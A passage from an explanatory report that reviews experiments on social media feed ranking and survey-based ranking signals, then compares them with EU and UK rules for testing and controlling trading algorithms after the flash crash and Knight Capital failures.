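The trial had ten main outcomes. If none of them had changed and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. The polarisation result is therefore fairly weak evidence on its own, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

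However, an index of users' recent experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from adding news and challenging stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that people may have valued some of the removed posts. They found no effect on well-being. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't maximising the time people spent there, so a platform may sometimes be able to improve its feed without losing engagement.

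A trial using the same technical system had an even less welcome result. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, using a filter that hid toxic posts and comments altogether for some of them. They expected that the filter might either help or hurt. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal proportion of non-toxic posts had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't explain the increase.

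Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers than from big creators and organisations. The researchers' explanation is that users learn what their friends care about even from rude posts, and lose that information when a filter hides them. This is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large. It is more than twice the improvement people reported after giving up Facebook for six weeks, and Stray and colleagues, in a much larger trial, found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down without hiding them. The experiment needs repeating with more people. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat angry posts in a feed as proof that the user is being harmed.

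### Why the results differ

The table sets out how the four trials that measured feelings about political parties compare.

| Trial | Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological, on Facebook and Instagram | About 44,000 | 3 months | Not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Either feed to the other, on X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Not significant |
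| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts, on X | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The index in the last trial moved by 0.027 standard deviations, slightly less than the smallest effect the first trial could reliably detect. The indexes aren't identical, but a chronological feed could have had an effect that size on Facebook, and Guess and colleagues would probably still have reported no significant change.

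An experiment's result also depends on how it changes the ranking. A chronological feed on Facebook contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues instead removed the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, then measured whether that dislike fell.

Effects also tend to be larger when researchers ask sooner and more specifically. Milli and colleagues asked participants about each tweet straight after they read it, and found clear differences in how people felt about the other side. In the experiment that removed hostile posts, warmth towards the other party rose by 3.2 degrees in surveys within the feed and by 2.1 degrees in the survey afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions about current events changed but party loyalty, which people form over decades, did not.

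The effect of a trial's duration is harder to determine. A short trial may pick up a reaction that soon wears off, or end before a slow effect, such as users following new accounts, builds up. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and only their trial clearly ran longer than that. Platforms also differ in how much political content a ranking change can affect. X has more of it, because people go there for politics more than they go to most other platforms.

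None of these trials can measure how creators would respond if everyone's feed changed. Suppose angry posts get 20% more views than calm ones because the ranking favours them. A trial then gives 1% of users a feed that treats both alike. Across the whole audience, angry posts still get 19.8% more views, so creators keep writing them, and both groups' feeds draw on the same supply of posts. If the platform gave everyone the new feed, the advantage would disappear and creators might write something else.

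Friendships between the two groups cause a similar problem. If people in the treatment group become calmer and share calmer posts, their friends in the control group will see those posts, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make a platform-wide change have a larger effect than their trial suggests. That is likely for a ranking that rewards constructive posts, but it may not hold for other rankings. A chronological feed, for example, rewards whoever posts most often, so creators might respond by flooding their followers with posts.

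Modelling can help a little. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how the effects of a chronological feed vary with the share of users who have it. In the model, the feed lowers engagement on average but spreads it more evenly across the accounts people already follow. The model can't show the effect of following new accounts because its users see only accounts they have reposted before.

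### The case that the effects are small

Someone who thinks the harm from ranking has been exaggerated can cite much of this evidence. The largest trial detected no effect, and the longest found a change of 0.027 standard deviations. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the most hostile political content from the feeds of people who saw plenty of it, and this changed their feelings by only 2 points out of 100. There can't be much more to gain from removing the remaining tenth. Anger rose and fell with the feed, but the survey afterwards showed no effect. Neither the trial of X's own algorithm nor the trial of the five new rankings found an effect on well-being.

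The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Ranking formulas probably didn't cause the growth in those groups.

This is a strong case against the claim that altering one person's feed for a few months will change their politics much, but a weaker one against broader claims. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a shift of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of that rise. A shift of that size means little for one person, but a platform can alter everyone's feed at once and keep the change in place indefinitely.

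The trials also mostly measured politics and mood. They could largely miss the harm to someone who keeps losing sleep to short videos, because that person's feelings about Republicans may be unchanged. A serious harm to a few people would also be hard to detect in an average. If a ranking made 2% of users worse off by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which even the largest of these trials would probably miss.

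A better test would change the ranking for whole communities, such as all users in randomly chosen cities, so that friends and local creators experience the change together. It would include new users from their first day, before the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. It would run for at least a year, cover use on phones, and measure regret and self-set time limits as well as attitudes. It would also record what creators posted, and report how many people were badly affected as well as the average effect.

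Only a platform could do all of this on a large scale, but researchers can already do some of it on open networks such as Bluesky. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that outsiders can build working feeds there and test them on consenting users without the company's permission. If community-wide trials of this kind also found effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, with no badly affected minority, it would be hard to keep arguing that ranking does serious harm to the people who use these feeds.

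## Changing the objective and checking the result

A platform that wants its feed to serve users better can change what the ranking rewards. Platforms have done this for years, mostly without publishing the results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a day-long workshop of 18 people, with seven platforms represented, and on public sources that include leaked company documents. It reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, and concludes that platforms could improve retention further by adding other signals, such as quality ratings and survey answers.

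### What a platform can change

The simplest option is to lower the weights on actions that people take on impulse, which requires no new data. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the rank of political posts. Deciding which actions are impulsive in general is harder. People at the workshop had found that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or following an author, tend to be better signs of lasting use than quick ones. But a furious comment also takes effort, so a weight that works for posts about recipes may be wrong for posts about politics.

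A platform can also add a quality rating that is the same for every viewer and comes from paid raters, a fixed rule or a model trained on human judgements. Ratings can catch problems that viewers miss, such as a false health claim, but someone at the platform has to decide what quality means. Quality ratings also often conflict with engagement. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, especially on politics and health.

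Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters. Post A is approved of by 90% of one party's supporters and 10% of the other's, while post B is approved of by 45% of each. Post A has the higher average approval, by 50% to 45%, but a ranking that scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group puts B first, by 45% to 10%. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, describes a small non-profit platform, Sparkable, that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed before.

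Stray and colleagues tested five methods. The one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties had no clear effect on polarisation and reduced time spent on X. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down cut the polarisation index by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening users' reported experiences. Less hostility between parties isn't the same as user welfare, though, and a rule that requires approval from both sides could bury posts that matter a great deal to a minority.

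Optimising for return visits is closer to what companies want. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to get it. That goal is hard to turn into ranking weights. Comparing many sets of weights takes large experiments that run for months, and estimates from ordinary usage data mix the effect of the posts with differences between the people who see them.

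Finally, users can adjust the ranking themselves, for example by muting a topic. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users touch any control other than the follow button, but this doesn't prove that the rest are content. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Some controls also change a video's ranking score only temporarily, such as the "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons described in Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023).

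Even rare button presses can improve the feed for everyone if a model learns to predict them. When Facebook added predictions of negative feedback, such as closing a post with the "x", users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Meta (2022) explained how it uses people's other activity on Facebook to infer such feedback when they have given none. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting users control recommendations in ordinary language, which could make their requests more precise. But participants at the workshop pointed out that people who rarely press a button may not write whole sentences either.

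### Turning survey answers into a ranking

Platforms can ask users directly through surveys, but they get very few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and they respond less than 2% of the time. That gives fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views, so the platform has to predict how users would answer about the other videos, much as it predicts likes. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys in this way.

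The first step is to choose whom to ask. Kuaishou asks about a video only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of it, so that the answer reflects some experience of the video. The drawback is that the system never asks people who swipe away at once. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, asked people about randomly chosen videos, including ones they had skipped.

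The next step is to correct for differences in who answers the survey. If 4% of heavy users respond but only 1% of light users do, each light user's answer should count four times as much as a heavy user's. This weighting corrects only for differences that the platform has recorded. If unhappy people ignore surveys more often than happy people with the same age, location and usage, the weighting won't correct for that.

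A model then learns to predict the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that takes the main ranker's predictions, such as the chance of a like, along with other information about the user and the video. It learns which combinations go with a high answer to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The model still depends heavily on engagement data, but uses them to predict an opinion. It is right about 63.2% of the videos it picks out as good matches, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb.

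Even a weak predictor can be useful when there are many videos to choose from. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If both follow a normal distribution, the top 1% of videos by prediction would actually score about 0.53 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.67 for a perfect predictor.

The last step is to add the prediction to the ranking score. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their formula uses the predicted probability p of a favourable answer:

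- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

Suppose three videos have scores of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.50 and predicted probabilities of 0.18, 0.60 and 0.80. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, the first drops to 0.50, the second stays at 0.52 and the third rises to 0.55, which reverses their order. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would be correctly promoted, and the lower threshold so that 60% of the videos below it would be correctly demoted. About two in five demotions are therefore mistakes, which is a reason to keep the demotions small.

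All three systems improved on the rankings they were tested against:

| System | Length of test | Users' opinions | Engagement and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on two feeds | 7 days | "Satisfied" up 0.5% and 0.9%; "dissatisfied" down 1.1% and 0.7% | Time in app up 0.3% and 0.4%; seven-day retention measure up 0.04% |
| Meta, on Facebook Reels | Not given | High ratings up 5.4%; low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
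| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

These results are encouraging, since users gave better answers and the companies didn't lose engagement. But companies have little reason to launch or publicise a change that loses them engagement, so the published tests probably overstate how often users' answers and engagement improve together. None of the three reported regret or well-being. Two later papers, *DrEM* (2026) and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), build on Kuaishou's model and report gains in "user satisfaction metrics". These metrics are retention, viewing and actions such as likes and follows, all of which measure engagement.

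### Getting more out of behaviour

Researchers have also proposed ways to infer what users value without a survey. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation. They link it to behaviour through an "anchor", one action whose meaning they think is clear. For Twitter's notifications, they chose the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

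An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose people press the button on 5% of the notifications they click but don't value. If they press it on 20 of 1,000 clicked notifications, about 400 of those were unwanted, because 20 is 5% of 400. A clicked notification therefore has a 60% chance of being valued. If they press it on only 2 of 1,000 notifications that led to a reply, 40 were unwanted, so a notification that leads to a reply has a 96% chance of being valued.

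On Twitter's own data, the estimated chance of value was 65% for a click, 84% for following a link and 93% for a reply. To give sensible estimates, the model had to allow for people often clicking on a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. Without that link, a click counted as evidence against value, with an estimate of only 32%. The model also put the chance of value for a long stay in the app at 91% when the notification brought the user there and 64% when the user was already in the app, a difference that a formula adding up separate weights can't capture.

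The anchor is the weak point, because someone who can't resist arguing with strangers may reply to every provocation and never press "See less often". The 93% could therefore be too high. The estimates also depend on the assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues (2020) checked that the estimates were in a plausible order, but left a comparison with users' survey answers for later work.

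Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits instead. They build on the distinction that Kleinberg and colleagues draw between impulse and considered choice. Each session makes further visits more likely, and their model splits that effect into two parts:

visit rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

Here t is the time since the session. The α₁ term represents impulse and the α₂ term utility. Each α is the expected number of extra visits that the session directly triggers, and each β is the rate at which that effect fades. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

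Suppose a moreish session and a useful one each trigger 0.3 extra visits, but the effect decays at β₁ = 2 per day for the moreish session and β₂ = 0.1 per day for the useful one. The moreish session produces 0.26 of those visits within a day and almost none after a week. The useful one produces only 0.03 within a day but is still bringing people back weeks later. A platform that measured next-day return would rate the moreish session about nine times as highly as the useful one. This is a concern for the survey question that Bakhshi and colleagues favoured over two others because it alone significantly improved predictions of who would return the next day.

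Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two parts, and they recovered both parts in synthetic data. This does not establish that the parts correspond to impulse and utility in real people. The model leaves out long-term addiction, and habits can fade slowly too. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, use stayed lower for weeks after the payments ended. The model would count a habit that lasts that long as utility.

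### An invented choice between three rankings

Suppose a platform has tested three new rankings against its current feed for six months. The numbers here are invented, and each is a percentage change.

| Ranking | Engagement | Survey score | Six-month retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more weight on watch time and replies | +3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B: some weight on predicted survey answers | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
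| C: mostly predicted survey answers | −2 | +4 | +0.3 |

To compare them, the platform has to decide how many points of engagement a point of survey score (s) or retention (r) is worth:

total = engagement + s × survey score + r × retention

| s | r | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | A |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | B |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 5 | 7.2 | C |

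The tests don't show which ranking to choose, because each is best under some set of weights. With r at 4, C scores higher than B if a survey point is worth more than about 1.3 points of engagement. A company that says it values users' opinions should be able to say how many points of engagement it would give up for one survey point.

The choice also depends on how accurate the survey is. Suppose the platform uses the weights in the last row, but the survey scores have a standard error of 2 points. If the true effects of past changes varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the formula for the optimiser's curse implies that half of any measured survey effect is probably noise. Halving the survey column gives B a total of 4 and C 3.2, so B is now the better choice. With four times as many answers, the standard error falls to 1 and C is ahead again, by 5.6 to 4.6.

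### How repairs fail

More answers don't help if the people giving them aren't typical of all users. Suppose only a quarter of users respond, and ranking C raises their scores by 4 points but does nothing for anyone else. The average gain across all users is then 1 point, and C's total in the last row falls from 7.2 to 1.2. If B's effect is the same for everyone, its total is still 5, which is now higher than C's.

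The new measure is also a proxy, and questions about single videos still don't capture time lost over a session. The wording of a question affects the results too. People at the workshop found that most posts qualify as "worth your time", and that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different results from asking whether it would make people angry. A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

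Li and colleagues support their question about satisfaction by showing that satisfied users also watched and interacted more than usual. Some agreement is reassuring, but answers that always matched engagement would be useless for correcting it, so the cases worth studying are those where the two differ.

Creators will adapt to the new objective as they did to the old one. A random survey is harder to manipulate than a like button because people can't volunteer to take it. But the platform ranks content by predicted survey answers, and a creator can imitate whatever the model associates with satisfied viewers without satisfying anyone. New answers should eventually expose this if the platform keeps collecting them and retrains the model. Ordinary users adapt too. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted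 with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

Short tests can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases where the cost in engagement changed over time:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gives users a partly chronological feed (2018) | Time spent down 3% after 10 days | Still falling when the test ended |
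| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality ratings from the ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

In both the YouTube and Facebook cases, prioritising quality appeared to cause a loss at first but later produced a gain. A team that judged the YouTube change at three weeks would have dropped it, and one that judged the Facebook ratings after a month might have removed them for everyone.

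People used social media less when their feeds were chronological. In the 2020 trial by Guess and colleagues, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In a Twitter experiment that began in 2016, users who had kept a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Adding survey or quality signals to an engagement-based ranking seems to reduce use far less than abandoning that ranking.

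### Checking the result

The best protection against misleading short tests is a holdout group, a random set of users who receive changes months or years after everyone else. Comparing them with other users shows the combined effect of everything the platform has launched in the meantime. According to Cunningham and colleagues, launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, while teams measure progress against holdout groups over 6 to 12 months. It isn't known how long a holdout needs to run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) found little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to have its effect, or how long the effect lasts.

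Holdout groups have to be large to measure welfare, because ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000 answers per group, or two million users per group if 2% respond. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who got its "meaningful social interactions" changes with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. Narrower questions, such as whether someone regretted their last session, should be easier to move. Like the trials in the previous section, holdout comparisons can't show how creators respond.

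Platforms should keep at least one measure of welfare out of both training and launch decisions. Meta trained its Reels model on answers to a question about interests, then reported better answers to a similar question. That shows that the model works as intended, but not that people are better off. Regret, or the gap between how long people meant to spend and how long they spent, would be a more independent test. If engineers try dozens of versions and keep whichever scores best on that measure, it is no longer independent, so they should test the winner again on new users.

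Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, so an assessor should also look for results broken down by group. Researchers have described a change to YouTube's recommender that was meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

Finally, the platform should repeat the tests after any material change to the model, the weights or the app itself. When Twitter began playing videos automatically, a video view presumably became weaker evidence of interest, even though the ranking formula had not changed. The effect of one correction can also depend on which others are already in place. The correction in *DrEM* raised follows by 1.2% when engineers added it to a ranker trained on behaviour, but by only 0.5% when added to the version that already used questionnaires.

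## How trading rules check algorithms before and after release

A platform can choose whether to keep a holdout group and whether to retest its feed after a change. But a firm that trades by algorithm in the EU or the UK must by law test an algorithm before release, limit what it can do while it runs, and review it every year. Regulators brought in duties like these after a series of market failures, and the two best known happened in the United States.

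### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in a little over half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 998.5 points, or about 9%. Investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe when a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, the CFTC, valued the contracts at over $4 billion.

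The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reported that the fund's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the same fund had made a sale of similar size that considered price and time as well as volume.

Volume is usually a fair sign of how much selling a market can absorb, but it also rises when fast traders buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If rapid resale pushed volume up to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even if the price was plunging and few real buyers were left. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, waiting orders to buy E-minis had already shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by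 early afternoon. The algorithm finished in 20 minutes, and the E-mini's price fell by about 3% in four of those minutes. The panic spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a penny.

The selling algorithm had followed its instructions, and the harm came from what those instructions did in a fragile market. The CFTC published the official findings in September 2010, in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Later research suggests that the fast traders weren't behaving unusually either. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transaction records for May 6 and the three days before it, and found that the most active fast traders kept to the same trading pattern as prices fell.

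Knight Capital's failure two years later was a plain software error. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the error to code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and didn't retest the code.

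In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran that old code, which no longer had the check that would have stopped it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want and lost over $460 million getting rid of them. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

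Knight missed several chances to prevent this or cut it short. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Engineers then made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

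### The procedure in RTS 6

The main EU rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. RTS 6 relies on firms' own managers, risk staff and auditors to check their algorithms, and no regulator tests or approves each one. This is because supervisors don't have the staff to examine every firm's systems, as *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* explains.

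Suppose a firm in London has written an algorithm to make a market in 50 shares. Before releasing it, the firm needs a clear method for developing and testing it. The method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in a stressed market, and that the firm can switch it off if necessary. The firm must run these tests on systems separate from those it uses for live trading. It also runs conformance tests, which check that the algorithm processes the exchange's data correctly and that its orders interact with the exchange's matching system as intended. It must repeat the conformance tests whenever it materially changes the algorithm or the exchange materially changes its own systems.

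The next stage is controlled deployment. The firm sets limits in advance on how many different shares the algorithm can trade, how many exchanges it can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its position. The firm might start with five of the 50 shares on one exchange and watch closely before adding more.

Once the algorithm is live, every order has to pass a set of pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block it before it reaches the market:

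- A price collar blocks orders too far from a reference price. With a collar of 5% around £10, the system would stop an order to buy at £11.
- Maximum order values and volumes stop orders that are unusually large, such as one with three extra zeros.
- Message limits cap how many times the firm can submit, change or cancel orders.
- An execution throttle counts how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a set number of repeats it disables the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

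A throttle like this could have stopped Knight's router within moments. Firms can send a blocked order only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, after the risk management function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

The firm also monitors the algorithm in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds of an event, including when the algorithm triggers an exchange's own trading halt. If something goes wrong, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange at once, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

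A separate surveillance system looks for market manipulation, such as misleading others about demand by placing large orders that the trader means to cancel. It normally has until the start of the next trading day to raise an alert, because manipulation often shows up only as a pattern across many orders. The firm reviews the system at least once a year to check that it isn't missing too much manipulation or raising too many false alarms.

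Someone designated by senior management must review any material change to a firm's live trading systems before the firm makes it, and must review bigger changes in more depth. Every year, the firm must also assess and validate all of its algorithms, strategies and controls, and fix any deficiencies it finds. This annual assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest volumes of messages and trades in the previous six months.

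The table shows who is responsible at each stage and what evidence they leave behind.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release or substantial update | A person designated by senior management authorises it | What changed and when, who changed it and who approved it |
| Live trading | The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor it | Trade and account records, checked against those of exchanges and brokers |
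| Suspected manipulation | Monitoring staff tell the compliance function, which reports to the exchange or regulator where appropriate | Order and trade data that the firm can replay |
| Annual review | Risk management writes the report, internal audit (if there is one) audits it, and senior management approves it | A validation report |
| Each order from a high-frequency firm | The firm records it immediately | Details of the order, including the person or algorithm behind the decision, kept for five years |

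A regulator that suspects a problem can therefore find out which algorithm placed an order and who approved its latest version. The code published by Twitter and X contains no comparable record of who approved a change to the ranking weights.

### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule focuses on orders as they enter the market, whereas RTS 6 also covers how a firm develops and tests each algorithm.

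The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months earlier, although because of a drafting error it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Knight had also reviewed its controls, but according to the SEC, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote live prices and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send bad orders.

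Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what the error cost the firm. Brokers have a strong financial reason to prevent such errors even without a regulator, but Knight's controls still failed.

### How firms apply the rules

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade on their own account were applying RTS 6. It found that self-assessments had improved since its last review in 2018, and that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Most released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. When moving an established algorithm to a new market, many firms reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one.

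Many firms also kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms. The better inventories described what each algorithm was meant to do and recorded who owned it, who could operate it, which markets it traded in and, in some cases, its risk limits. A similar inventory for X's feed would include the feed's goals, which are missing from its published weights.

The weaknesses were mostly in documentation and in how much the firms' overseers understood. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Some firms had out-of-date policies or no written testing procedure, and some compliance staff didn't know enough about the algorithms to challenge the people who built them. The FCA also found that some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked, and considered conduct risks, such as misleading other traders or damaging the market's integrity, more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than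 in testing. By the time surveillance picks up a problem, other people may already have lost money. The FCA required some of the firms to attest to their progress. It didn't publish how many firms had each weakness, so its review doesn't show how common they are, even among the ten.

*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* gives a less flattering picture, based on interviews in 2021 with 19 people, including 13 senior staff at investment firms and three regulators. One interviewee recalled that, a month before RTS 6 took effect, their firm hired consultants to do the minimum. Another admitted that their firm had slowed down some algorithms to escape stricter requirements. An experienced compliance specialist couldn't read code. Hardly anyone complained about price collars and order limits, which could mean that the controls work smoothly, or that firms set them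 so loosely that they rarely block anything.

The interviewees came from the author's professional network, so they may not be typical. They generally supported the aims of RTS 6, and none could recall a serious incident that resulted from poor checks before release. The author considers whether the absence of major incidents during the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine is evidence that the rules work, but points out that places without RTS 6 reportedly had none either.

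A flash crash still hit the Nordic markets in 2022, more than four years after RTS 6 took effect. In response, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, and national regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA followed up with its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which it says is meant to help national regulators take the same approach where their supervision had diverged.

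One of those differences was in what firms counted as a single trading strategy. Some firms group many markets and instruments into one strategy, while others claim to have thousands, and both practices make it hard for a supervisor to trace bad behaviour to its source. ESMA now defines a strategy by its trading objective, such as market making or arbitrage. It also expects firms to state in their annual self-assessment whether they comply with each article of RTS 6.

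The briefing divides pre-trade controls into soft blocks and hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it, while a hard block stops the order, and traders mustn't be able to get round it by changing the limit themselves or splitting the order up. ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to a whole order as well as to the small orders an algorithm divides it into. At Knight, for example, a limit on the size of each small order wouldn't have stopped the router, which kept sending them after the original order was complete.

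ESMA is also concerned about algorithms that change gradually. Suppose a firm treats a change of more than 5% in typical order size as material, and a machine-learning model that retrains every week increases order size by 2% each time. No single update would require a new test, but after ten weeks the orders would be 22% larger. ESMA advises firms to guard against small recalibrations adding up, and suggests they consider testing again after retraining a model. Small changes could easily add up in the same way in a recommender system that learns continually from new clicks.

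Some firms now use more advanced AI to produce trading signals, which simpler algorithms then turn into orders without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce when they set their limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify trading by AI as high-risk, so most of the protection has to come from RTS 6. That regulation was written before these methods were common and doesn't mention AI.

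### Objections to self-testing and annual review

The most obvious objection to RTS 6 is that firms test their own algorithms. Legal scholars have questioned whether this is good public policy, including Raschner (2021) in *Algorithms put to test*, a working paper on mandatory market simulations. Self-testing works best when the firm would bear the cost of a failure, as Knight did. It is less reliable when an algorithm makes money for the firm at other people's expense, because the firm has little reason to look for the problem. Some industry respondents to ESMA's consultation on RTS 6 wanted a team independent of the developers to run the tests. That would reduce conflicts of interest within the firm, but the testers would still work for a company that profits from the algorithm.

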